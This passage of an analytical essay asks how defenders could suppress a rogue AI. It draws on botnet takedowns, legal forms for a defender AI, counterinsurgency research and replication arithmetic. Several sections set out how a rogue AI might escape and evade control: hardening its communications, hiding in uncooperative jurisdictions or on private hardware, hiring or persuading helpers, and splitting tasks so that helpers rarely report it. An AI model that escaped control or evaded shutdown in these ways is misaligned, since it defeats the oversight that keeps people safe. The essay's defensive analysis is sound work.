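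The file also contained a timer that triggered the removal of Emotet on April 25. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the number of computers at roughly one million. The police didn't remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. In November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown, Emotet's operators began to rebuild their botnet using computers infected with TrickBot, which Emotet had once helped to spread. Those computers may have got TrickBot another way, but the comeback shows the risk of removing only one of several linked threats.

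In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the KV botnet, a network of hundreds of American home and office routers that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon used to hide the origin of its attacks. Most of the routers were too old to receive security updates. SecurityWeek reported that the FBI used the botnet's own control mechanism to delete the malware. The FBI also blocked the routers from contacting the devices that controlled the botnet. In *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the U.S. Department of Justice said that the government had tested the procedure on the relevant router models and that it didn't affect their normal functions. As with Hajime, restarting a router removed the protection.

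Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that the hackers soon tried to recover, contacting about 3,000 devices over four days, including a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. Lumen, a large network operator, responded by blocking all traffic between its network and the servers the hackers were using. It did the same to their backup servers in January, by which time the main part of the botnet appeared to be dead. Lumen could block the traffic without entering anyone's router because it passed through Lumen's own equipment.

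A sister network called JDY survived but shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650. Uren (2026) noted in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that by September 2026 it had more than doubled in size since the operation. Uren described the contest as a cycle in which the United States discovers and disrupts a botnet and China rebuilds it.

Another Chinese state-sponsored group used a program called PlugX to steal information. French police and a security company, Sekoia.io, found that PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete itself. The FBI tested the command and obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. It used the command to remove PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The group's hackers could still write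 a new version.

#### The 2026 operations

Sality, a botnet dating from 2003, was harder to shut down because it had no central server. Infected machines passed instructions directly to each other. Kapko (2026) reported in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that Sality infected more than 11 million devices in its lifetime, though only about 15,000 machines remained by the end.

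CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains how, on August 31, the security company isolated machines infected with the Sality malware, working with the FBI and police in several countries. Each machine kept a list of others it could contact and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Sality never verified who was on the network, so CrowdStrike could join it by following the same communication rules as an infected machine. It then invalidated the real entries on the lists and replaced them with its own servers. The operator could no longer reach the infected machines, but the malware on them remained active until the owners removed it.

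Other operations in 2026 relied more on seizures. In March, American authorities seized web addresses and servers behind four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). In November, they removed Gootloader, malware that criminals used to prepare ransomware attacks, from over 100 servers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, according to the department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

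| Operation | Machines reached | Known side effects | What happened to the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper, early 1970s | A few dozen at most | None | No known return |
| Welchia, 2003 | At least tens of thousands | Disrupted Navy and State Department networks | Patched machines became immune to Blaster |
| Hajime, from 2016 | About 95,000 at its peak | Left a backdoor on each device | Mirai's code lived on |
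| Emotet, 2021 | About a million | None reported | Returned within ten months |
| KV routers, 2023–24 | Hundreds | None reported | Main part died, sister network grew |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | 4,258 in the US | None reported | Hackers still free |
| Sality, 2026 | Over 15,000 | None reported | Too early to judge |

The court-ordered operations look much safer than Welchia, but they weren't clearly better at eradicating their targets. Most of the evidence on safety comes from the agencies and companies that ran the operations, which have little reason to publicise mistakes. Still, an outage on the scale of the Navy's would have been hard to hide.

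### Copying under supervision

Several of the official operations copied some of the attackers' methods. The FBI changed software on private computers without asking their owners. It didn't warn the owners of computers infected with PlugX because the hackers might have adjusted their malware, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. In the Emotet, KV and PlugX operations, officials sent instructions through channels that criminals or spies had built. CrowdStrike disguised its servers as members of a criminal network.

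Officials limited this copying in ways the worm authors did not. The officials' programs couldn't spread, so they reached only machines already infected. The FBI tested its commands beforehand and said it collected no content from the computers. A judge set the scope of each American warrant, and the last PlugX warrant expired on a fixed date. Afterwards, the FBI arranged for internet providers to tell the owners what it had done.

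The limits on a defender's actions matter more than whether it borrowed a technique. Welchia caused most of its damage by spreading on its own and using up network capacity. Hajime was risky because an anonymous person could run any program on other people's infected devices. An AI defender that sent one tested deletion command to a list of computers approved by a judge would avoid both problems, even if it used the rogue AI's own channel.

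However, a rogue AI may not have such a convenient channel. PlugX came with a command to delete itself, and CrowdStrike found that Sality's operator couldn't fix the weaknesses in the botnet's communication rules, which hadn't changed in 20 years. A capable AI could rewrite its rules within hours and require its copies to prove their identity to each other. It could study these takedowns before it escaped. The botnet cases show that supervised copying can be safe, but it would probably work less often against a rogue AI than they suggest.

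The clearest copying in these cases was between attackers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that after the operators of a botnet called Kimwolf found a way to infect devices hidden inside home networks, several rivals copied the method and competed for the same devices. To shut Kimwolf down, police needed the addresses of its servers and the cooperation of the companies that hosted them, not the ability to spread a botnet.

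### Where court orders stop working

#### Systems with nobody in charge

A court order works through a person or company that can carry it out, so attackers have looked for systems that no single person or company controls. The authorities disrupted four botnets in March 2026, including Kimwolf. A version of Kimwolf active since February was still running months later, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. Its devices looked up the location of their control server in a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that thousands of computers store, so no registrar could take the address away as it could an ordinary web address. If the lookup failed, the devices used Tor, a network that hides where a server is.

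Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found that the developers had added the Tor backup in response to takedowns in December 2025. Attackers therefore face pressure to adapt too, in this case to a method that only defenders could use.

Defenders can disrupt a botnet that uses a blockchain. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a coordinated operation against malware that used a blockchain as one of four control channels. More importantly, a blockchain can pass on messages but can't supply the computing power to run a large model, so a rogue AI that hid its communications this way could still depend on a data centre whose owner can switch it off.

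#### Jurisdiction

A warrant generally applies only in the country whose court issued it. Authorities had to act in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania to seize the addresses linked to Sality, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. Researchers traced the servers behind the newer version of Kimwolf to Russia, where American police can't expect the same help. A rogue AI could choose hosts in such countries. Control of infrastructure can sometimes reach further than a warrant. European police changed a file on Emotet servers in their own countries, and computers on other continents downloaded it.

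A government that sent a defender AI into foreign computers could face civil claims. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation* (2026) cites a recent case in which the UK Supreme Court denied Bahrain immunity from such claims over the hacking of people in Britain.

The United States is nevertheless widening the role of private companies. On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering a programme to vet firms for operations against foreign cybercriminals (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026, *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*). The firms would work under federal direction and couldn't target groups that belong to a foreign government, according to The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad*. WilmerHale doubts that the programme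 authorises private offensive operations in the usual sense.

The argument that competition pushes defenders to drop their restraints also applies to legal limits, because a government under pressure can change the rules. Defenders could then adopt more of their opponents' methods without breaking any law, so legal authority prevents imitation only as long as lawmakers and courts keep the limits in place.

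#### Speed

The Emotet takedown took more than two years of coordinated work, according to *Police Have Disrupted the Emotet Botnet* (Schneier, 2021). Police work against Sality goes back to 2017, according to Europol. A rogue AI that doubled its resources every two months could grow about 4,000-fold in two years, unless it ran out of machines first.

Judges don't seem to have caused most of the delay in acting against the KV botnet. It had been active since at least February 2022. A court approved the first warrant on December 6, 2023, and Lumen believes the operation was under way within two days. Investigators spend much of their time finding infected machines, understanding the malware and testing a remedy. AI could speed up all of this work without weakening anyone's rights.

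The hackers also responded quickly, starting eight straight hours of work on December 8 to restore the KV botnet. A rogue AI might react in minutes, so defenders would have to cut off all its known copies at nearly the same moment. Judges could help by approving emergency orders in advance for defined situations, such as an AI copying itself between data centres. But if these orders became too broad, the judge's approval would no longer be a real check.

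#### Private hardware

Once a developer has released a model's weights, no court can recall every copy. Police also can't order a cloud company to cut off a model that is running in somebody's basement. They could get a warrant to search the basement, but they would first have to find out where it is. Tracking advanced chips wouldn't help if the AI ran on ordinary consumer hardware.

A rogue AI running outside data centres would have much less computing power than one inside. It might run slowly, support only a few copies or have to use a smaller model. Control of data centres can therefore suppress rogue AI even without eradicating it. The danger is greatest where a little computing power is enough to do severe damage, for example by helping someone make a pathogen. Better models that run on cheaper hardware would weaken this control over time.

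### An AI that breaks no law

The Existential Risk Observatory argues that a defender AI that follows its operators' wishes has to obey the law because its operators do, so it may have no right to stop another AI that is gathering power legally. It concludes that if an AI could take over without breaking the law, defenders couldn't stop it.

If the owner of a dangerous AI wants help, a defender can shut the AI down even if it hasn't committed a crime. The Observatory thinks that without the owner's consent, perhaps only an official police AI could act, and only against an AI that was breaking the law. Some owners might refuse consent because they want their AI to take over, believing that it would govern better than people or that a rival's AI would otherwise take over first.

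The Observatory's conclusion is too strong if it means that defenders could do nothing. They could lawfully improve security, warn the public or compete with the AI for customers and influence. The Observatory accepts that such measures might prevent or postpone a takeover. A cloud company could also decline to renew a contract, and a legislature could ban the behaviour once people understood the danger. Regulators in other fields often act before anyone is hurt, for instance by closing a restaurant with a dirty kitchen.

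But new laws require political support, which may come too late. Broad powers to stop any AI that might be dangerous could also threaten ordinary people and businesses. The Observatory acknowledges both problems and expects a public backlash against any powerful AI that ignored the law. It therefore treats legal constraints on defenders as fairly firm, even though a rogue AI has none.

### Five legal forms for a defender AI

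What a defender AI may do depends partly on who runs it. The Observatory lists five types of organisation that fight hostile people within the law, and suggests a defender AI could take any of these forms.

A **private security company** would protect customers who had agreed to let it into their systems. US law broadly bars companies from breaking into anyone else's, according to WNYC's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*. This arrangement would suit most everyday defence, including finding and fixing flaws. CrowdStrike's part in the Sality operation shows that a company can do more when it works with the authorities.

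A police AI could act without a device owner's consent if it had a warrant and evidence of a crime. LeCun's comparison with police fits this kind of defender best, and the FBI's operations against the KV botnet and PlugX malware are the closest existing model. A police AI would face the same problems of jurisdiction and speed as human police.

An **army** AI would be better suited to defending against an attack from abroad, especially one backed by a foreign government. It could use force that police are not allowed to use, but a mistaken attack on another country's data centre could start a war. It would also be the kind of heavily armed defender that worried Russell.

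An AI in the **security services** could secretly look for threats before anyone had committed a crime. That would help against a rogue AI that was quietly preparing, but few outsiders could check what the defender was doing. Of the forms a defender could take, this one would face the most pressure towards secrecy, which could let it hide its own violations.

The Observatory says that a defender in any of these four forms would have to be reliably aligned with a country's political leaders. A company could also transfer a powerful AI to the government, which would have more legal freedom to use it. This arrangement would keep the defender under human control, but it wouldn't protect the public from leaders who misused it.

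The fifth form is a **sovereign**, which might not answer to any political leadership. The Observatory suggests such an AI might have to seek a democratic mandate, but is unsure whether people would accept this. A sovereign could avoid many of the limits on warrants and jurisdiction because it would make the rules itself. For the same reason, no court could reliably order it to stop, and the public's safety would depend on its drives.

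## Will people help the defenders, and would imitation cost them that help?

A court order is useful only once investigators know whom to serve it on. They often learn this from people with no official role, such as an accountant who can't explain a cloud bill or a technician who finds a server nobody ordered. Defenders can ask for such help openly. A rogue AI has to pay people for help, trick them into giving it or persuade them, and AI systems can already do some of this.

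### What people can supply

Besides reporting what they see, people do physical work. Somebody has to unplug an infected server, replace an old router or drive to a warehouse to see what is in it. A rogue AI also needs people for physical tasks, such as installing hardware or collecting a parcel.

Companies can share data. A bank's payment records and a cloud provider's usage logs may together reveal that a customer doesn't exist, even if neither would alone. Suppliers such as landlords, chip dealers and companies that make DNA to order can also refuse customers they don't trust, without a warrant and before anyone has committed a crime.

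The more people a rogue AI involves, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If it uses *n* helpers and each independently reports it with probability *r*, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. As a made-up example, if 50 helpers each have a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them stay silent is about 8 percent. If people trust the defenders less and *r* falls to 2 percent, that chance rises to about 36 percent.

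A rogue AI can also lower *r* by splitting its work into errands that look harmless. If each of 50 helpers has only a 0.5 percent chance of noticing and reporting something, there is a 78 percent chance that none of them will.

### Hiring, deceiving and persuading people

In February 2026, a start-up called RentAHuman opened a website where AI agents can post jobs for people, choose workers and pay them. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites WIRED's count of more than 518,000 sign-ups by the middle of that month. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports about 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

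RentAHuman had plenty of willing workers, about 47 for every ad, but early users had trouble getting jobs done. A reporter worked on the site for two days and earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 post office pickup that attracted 30 applicants but was still not done. The start-up has since moved on to larger trials, including a laundromat that an AI manages, according to its profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor.

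Existing law barely covers such jobs. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so contract and labour law don't fit jobs where the agent does the hiring. A worker may have nobody to sue for unpaid wages, and investigators may have no employer to question. Governments could require hiring sites to identify the person or company behind each agent. But a rogue AI could use a stolen identity, or pose as a human client on an ordinary freelance site, where workers rarely meet their clients.

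A rogue AI may be able to get people to run errands by paying or lying to them, but it would probably need to persuade someone to give riskier help, such as hosting a copy of it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and giving it the right instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

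AI can also persuade people of things that are false. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues had people take a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now far behind the best, was more successful than human persuaders who could earn money for succeeding, both when steering people towards right answers and when steering them towards wrong ones.

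Changing someone's opinion or quiz answer is much easier than getting them to risk prison. Still, a rogue AI could approach many people and would need only a few to agree. If it contacted 100,000 people and one in 10,000 agreed, it would have ten helpers. But if one in 1,000 reported the approach, defenders would receive 100 reports. Mass persuasion is therefore better suited to an AI that no longer needs to hide than to one still preparing in secret.

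Defenders could use the same persuasive skill to win public support. But if the most persuasive version of a model is also less accurate, operators who judge a campaign by how many people it wins over will tend to choose the version that misleads. They would then have copied a rogue AI's method, and they would lose support if people found out.

### What unequal wars suggest about restraint

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in wars between strong armies and weak opponents who hide among civilians. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) examined wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power as a side's population multiplied by the size of its armed forces, and halved the stronger side's total to allow for its other commitments.

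He then divided strategies into direct ones, meant to destroy the enemy's ability to fight by attacking its forces, and indirect ones, meant to destroy its will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is what he called barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, especially by attacking civilians. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, but only 37 percent of those in which one side's was direct and the other's indirect. These mismatched wars also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7. Arreguín-Toft thought that delay helps the weaker side because the stronger side's public expects a quick victory and loses patience.

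He found all four combinations in the American war in Vietnam:

| American strategy | Opponent's strategy | Example | Who prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Battles between regular units | United States |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Search and destroy missions | Guerrillas |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Bombing of North Vietnam | North Vietnam |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Phoenix, a programme to kill guerrilla leaders | United States |

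These results suggest that imitation can work militarily, since a strong army that can't beat guerrillas by direct attack does better once it turns to barbarism. Arreguín-Toft accepted this, but he concluded that barbarism always backfires when the aim is lasting political control. France used torture to defeat insurgents quickly in the Battle of Algiers in 1957. When the public learned of it, opposition grew in France and resistance grew in Algeria, and France gave up the country a few years later.

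The US also had a lawful alternative in Vietnam. Small units of Marines lived alongside village militias, secured one village and then patrolled outwards until they met the next unit. Arreguín-Toft judged this effective but slow, and he advised strong states to train forces for this work and prepare the public for a long war. The same advice would suit defenders who can suppress rogue AI but not eradicate it, because a government that promises a quick and total victory may lose support even while its methods are working.

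The percentages need some caution. Arreguín-Toft's figures for each half-century imply that the two sides used opposite approaches in only about 22 of some 170 wars, and that the weaker side won about 14 of those. When strategies changed during a war, he usually classified the war by the last combination. He also warned that the correlation doesn't establish causation.

Arreguín-Toft also qualified Waltz's claim that competition makes rivals alike. He agreed that armies copy what succeeds, but thought they copied within their own regions. After 1945 the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union all built mechanised forces for a war in Europe, while rebels in Algeria, Cuba and Vietnam copied Mao's guerrilla war in China. So when the two kinds of force met, they fought in very different ways.

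### Armies that lose their informants

Strong armies usually find it harder to locate guerrillas than to defeat them. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) uses this to explain why states routinely defeated insurgents in the nineteenth century but did so less and less often in the twentieth. Soldiers who lived off the land and walked through villages had to talk to people, so they learned much more than soldiers who travel in armoured vehicles and have their own supply lines. In data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005, more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004, one much more mechanised than the other.

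This suggests that defenders could lose human help even without copying a rogue AI. An operator that automates everything to gain speed may leave people with nobody to call. A technician who finds a strange server is more likely to report it to an investigator she knows than through a web form.

Harming people loses their help more directly. In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Condra and Shapiro tracked weekly violence in all 104 districts of Iraq from February 2004 to February 2009. They combined records of about 169,000 insurgent attacks and almost 20,000 incidents in which civilians died. Because chance largely determines where a stray bullet goes, they could treat changes in civilian deaths somewhat like a natural experiment after allowing for local trends.

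After Coalition forces killed civilians, insurgents attacked more often. A typical incident, with two deaths, led to about 0.9 extra attacks the following week in a district of average size, and the effect lasted between two and five weeks. After insurgents killed civilians, attacks fell, but the effect was weaker and lasted only about a week. In Sunni areas, where insurgents were most popular, attacks did not clearly fall.

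Condra and Shapiro thought civilians punished whichever side had hurt them, giving the Coalition less information when it was responsible and more when insurgents were. The pattern of attacks fits this explanation. Coalition killings of civilians led to more shootings and roadside bombs, which a neighbour's tip can prevent, but not to more rocket attacks from a distance. Condra and Shapiro also checked whether mechanised units, which had heavier weapons and poorer information, could explain the results, and found no sign that they did.

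*The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2017) tested the explanation more directly by counting tips. Between June 2007 and June 2008, for every two civilians Coalition forces killed, they received about two fewer tips the next week. When insurgents killed two civilians, the Coalition received about one extra tip. A few tips can matter a great deal. One led troops to a bomb factory, and others helped the United States find and kill the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq.

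These effects are real but modest. Condra and Shapiro's main statistical model explained only about 0.2 percent of the weekly variation in attacks. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reached a different answer. It found that civilian casualties increased violence in Afghanistan, probably by helping insurgents recruit, but found no similar reaction in Iraq. Condra and Shapiro's later study used more detailed methods, but the disagreement suggests that the size of the effect depends on the war and on how researchers measure it.

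### How imitation could leave defenders weaker

In the contest formula used earlier, a defender's strength is *eD*, where *e* is the effectiveness it keeps under restraint and *D* is its resources. Dropping restraint raises *e*. But many of the resources come from other people, who let defenders into their machines, share their records and report what they see, so *D* falls if they stop helping.

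Suppose restraint halves the defenders' effectiveness and they have ten times the rogue AI's resources. Their effective lead is 5 to 1, which gives them an 83 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1. If dropping all restraint makes them lose 60 percent of their resources, the lead shrinks to 4 to 1 and their chance falls to 80 percent. In general, doubling effectiveness is worthwhile only if defenders lose less than half of their total resources, including what other people contribute. The choice is also hard to reverse, because operators can restore a restraint in a day but may need years to regain trust.

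This argument is strongest against methods that do visible damage. If a defender shut down a hospital's network while chasing a rogue AI, every other hospital would have a reason to lock it out, but quietly removing malware from an old router might annoy almost nobody. Civilian deaths are an extreme harm, and people may react very differently to an unauthorised software update.

### Evidence that indiscriminate force can work

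Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, found that shelling reduced insurgent attacks, the opposite of what most researchers expected. The study covers 159 Russian artillery strikes on towns and villages in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005, which killed at least 265 people. Many of the strikes were close to random, because Russian doctrine called for firing at irregular intervals without evidence of enemy movement, and some of the remaining shelling came from drunken soldiers. Lyall could therefore compare 73 shelled settlements with 74 similar ones that weren't shelled.

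In the 90 days after a strike, insurgent attacks from shelled villages fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50, while those from comparable villages fell only from 2.15 to 2.05. Lyall put the reduction due to shelling at 24 percent. If the insurgents had just moved next door, attacks would have risen in neighbouring villages, but they didn't. Lyall suggested that villagers may have blamed the insurgents for attracting fire and pressed them to stop.

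Lyall stressed that such shelling is a war crime and warned against inferring who wins wars from what happens in 90 days. He also couldn't compare shelling with an effort to win people over, because Russia hadn't made one.

*Random or Retributive?* (2016) drew on detailed accounts from Chechen villages and found that retaliation took months. After random violence, it came from the same area at least six months later. After violence meant as punishment, avengers waited at least nine months and struck elsewhere to protect their own villages. A study limited to 90 days and nearby settlements would miss both. These accounts don't show how much retaliation there was overall, so they weaken Lyall's finding without overturning it.

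Extreme repression may also work where moderate repression fails. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II* describes research by the political scientist Zhukov, who studied more than 35,000 incidents of government violence in Chechnya and checked the results against data from 71 other countries. Governments that used some repression, but not enough to crush their opponents, did worst. They had lost the public's acceptance and left the rebels able to escalate.

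Democratic governments and regulated companies would probably end up in this middle position if they copied a rogue AI. Laws and voters would stop them well short of monitoring every computer, but they might still break into enough machines to lose the owners' goodwill.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Arreguín-Toft points out that guerrillas need somewhere to hide and people who support them. Villagers feed them, warn them and replace their losses. A rogue AI needs computers to run on, but it can copy itself to an unpatched one whose owner has never heard of it. Winning over the population wouldn't deprive it of recruits, and the link between civilian deaths and recruitment in Afghanistan has no close equivalent for a rogue AI.

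The evidence in favour of harsh force applies even less well to rogue AI. If shelling worked in Chechnya because villagers put pressure on insurgents they knew, it worked only because those insurgents cared what the villagers thought or needed their help. A rogue AI may do neither. Punishing the owners of infected computers could make other owners more careful, but a government could achieve much of that with ordinary fines for neglecting security.

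Ordinary people would probably also have less information to give the defenders. Iraqis often knew who the insurgents were, but people whose routers belong to a botnet usually don't know it, so they can't report it. A network operator can see suspicious traffic that no customer would notice. The most important help against a rogue AI may therefore come from a few cloud companies, banks and network operators, and from their engineers. Governments can compel some of this help, but they can't compel an engineer to follow up an odd reading that nobody else has seen.

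Ordinary people become more important when a rogue AI needs something physical, such as its own laboratory, warehouse or power supply, because it then has to involve people who could tell others about it. Better robots would weaken this constraint by reducing the number of people it had to hire. Ordinary people pose little threat to an AI that can run entirely on stolen computers.

### Public distrust of AI

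People would be asked to trust defender AI at a time when many distrust AI in general. In an AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026).

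Neither question was about AI that protects people from other AI. Someone who fears AI might be quick to report a rogue system but just as quick to refuse a defender access to their computer. Distrust could also make the public less forgiving, since people who already suspect that all powerful AI is dangerous may see one reckless act by a defender as proof.

Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Defenders may therefore find it hardest to get permission in some of the countries with the most data centres. They could make it easier for owners to agree by letting them choose what a defender may do, keeping a person available to answer questions and paying for any damage. A rogue AI would find it hard to match this offer because courts can't hold it to its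 promises.

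## Does stopping a rogue AI at large require another AI to hunt it?

Defenders can hunt a rogue AI by finding and removing its copies, or harden its potential targets by making them difficult to attack. If a computer's owner won't let a defender AI in to search for a rogue AI, defenders can still help the owner secure the machine. A sensible defence would use both approaches, but hardening requires much less imitation of the rogue AI than some forms of hunting do.

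### Armoured sheep and hunted wolves

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a critique of the *AI 2027* scenario, Vitalik Buterin wrote that defence should be more about "armor the sheep" and less about "hunt down all the wolves". He thought that hunting every wolf would require one dominant power that watches everyone. Without one, countries alarm each other when they build up their means of surveillance and attack, a problem known as the security dilemma. A powerful AI could also take over a centralised system of hunters and use it to attack.

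Buterin's proposed defences against engineered diseases include air filters and ultraviolet lamps, which he guessed could cut transmission fourfold. Tests that quickly tell infected people to stay at home might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold, so a patient who would otherwise infect 15 people would infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. For software, he expected developers to run AI bug-finders on their code before releasing it. People would also have an AI on their own devices that was loyal to them and warned them when something was trying to manipulate them.

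An air filter uses none of a rogue AI's skills or methods. The bug-finder and the personal AI have some of the same skills, but they don't need the rogue AI's methods, because they work on code and messages that people have chosen to give them.

Kokotajlo agreed that armour is better when people have the choice, but he thought they sometimes don't. Societies hunt down murderers because they can't feasibly give everyone body armour. He wanted to decide case by case, though for superintelligence he insisted that the most powerful AIs be aligned. He also pointed out that in the scenario's worse ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. People would have no loyal AI to warn them about manipulation. The lack of loyalty would be a bigger problem in a hunter AI, because it would need more power and access than a program that checks messages.

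The comparison with murder supports hunting a rogue AI but not copying its methods, since detectives catch murderers without killing anyone. The comparison is also incomplete, because a rogue AI, unlike a murderer, can copy itself. Catching half of all murderers achieves something lasting, but if defenders remove half the copies of a rogue AI, the other half can replace them.

### How many copies must defenders remove?

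Suppose that the number of rogue copies doubles every two months when nobody interferes. In one month it grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, so 100,000 copies become about 141,000. To get back to 100,000, defenders must remove about 41,000 of them, or 29 percent. If the number doubles every *T* months, the share they must remove each month is

*r* = 1 − 2^(−1/*T*)

| Doubling time without removals | Share to remove each month |
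|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% |
| 2 months | 29% |
| 4 months | 16% |
| 6 months | 11% |
| 12 months | 6% |

The defenders don't have to multiply as the rogue AI does. As long as they hold the number of rogue copies steady, they have the same amount of work every month. Starting early helps a great deal, because they would have to remove about 414,000 copies a month to hold the number steady at a million.

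Getting rid of the rogue AI altogether is much harder. If defenders removed 40 percent of copies a month, the number would halve about every four months. At that rate, it would take almost six years to get from 100,000 copies to one. If they removed only 20 percent a month, the number would keep growing, though it would take more than five months to double.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues gave the same condition in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) for AI agents that earn money and use it to rent more machines. These agents persist as a group if they start new copies faster than others can take them down. The growth rates in the table are hypothetical, but *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that AI models have already hacked computers and copied themselves in tests.

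#### Finding copies and reaching them

The share of copies that defenders remove is the share they find multiplied by the share of those they can shut down. If they find 60 percent each month and can shut down half of what they find, they remove 30 percent, which is just enough to stop growth if the number of copies would otherwise double every two months. A more skilled defender AI might find more copies, but it wouldn't help with copies already found on machines that defenders have no lawful way to reach.

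An average can also obscure a place where defenders can't remove copies. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 copies run in a country that refuses to help, and start their new copies there too. Even if defenders removed all the others in a day, those 10,000 could grow to 100,000 in less than seven months, unless the country ran out of suitable machines.

Access is uncertain even within one country. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut off an escaped AI's electricity at short notice. Officials would also have to find where the AI was running, and on-site backup power might keep it going. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

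Detection has gaps too. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that detection relies on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer. Neither helps much if somebody downloads an open model and modifies it. They also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

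In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments inside these companies, but couldn't make them highly robust against people trying to shut them down. According to Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months, so the conclusion about shutting them down may already be out of date.

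#### Slowing the growth

Defenders can also make their task easier by slowing replication. If they lengthen the doubling time from two months to six, the share of copies they must remove each month falls from 29 to 11 percent. Cloud companies can help by checking who their customers are, and computer owners by fixing the flaws that a rogue AI uses to get into new machines, which leaves fewer places for new copies.

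*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that companies deploying agents limit how many copies an agent can start and how much it can spend. They have to set these limits beforehand, because nobody could enforce a shutdown across a population of agents that had already escaped. Customer checks are also imperfect, and in the rogue-replication version of *AI 2027*, some rogue AIs get past them with stolen identities or paid helpers.

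The growth rate may itself depend on the number of copies, because agents that work together can be better at breaking into computers. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, built a simple model of this. In each period, a population loses a fraction *μ* of its members and makes a joint attempt to get more machines. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, which rises with the size of the population, and a success adds *κ* new members for each existing one. The population can be expected to grow only if

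*κp* > *μ*

A small group may fail to meet this condition while a larger group of the same agents meets it. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a group of 16 shrinks, but a group larger than about 463 grows without limit. They conclude that a developer who tests only small groups could miss the danger.

If defenders got a population below the threshold and kept up the same rate of removal, the rest would tend to die out. A higher removal rate raises the threshold. In the same example, increasing *μ* by half raises it from 463 to about 21,000.

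These numbers are only illustrations, and Crawley and Tanaka didn't mean the model to make precise predictions. They assumed that a population loses the same fraction of its members whatever its size. In practice, a large population might be easier to notice, or might overwhelm the people trying to remove it.

### Three options of last resort

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world and threatened an imminent catastrophe, defenders might not have time to remove it gradually. Vermeer (2025) examined this case for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He considered three responses that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

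#### A high-altitude nuclear pulse

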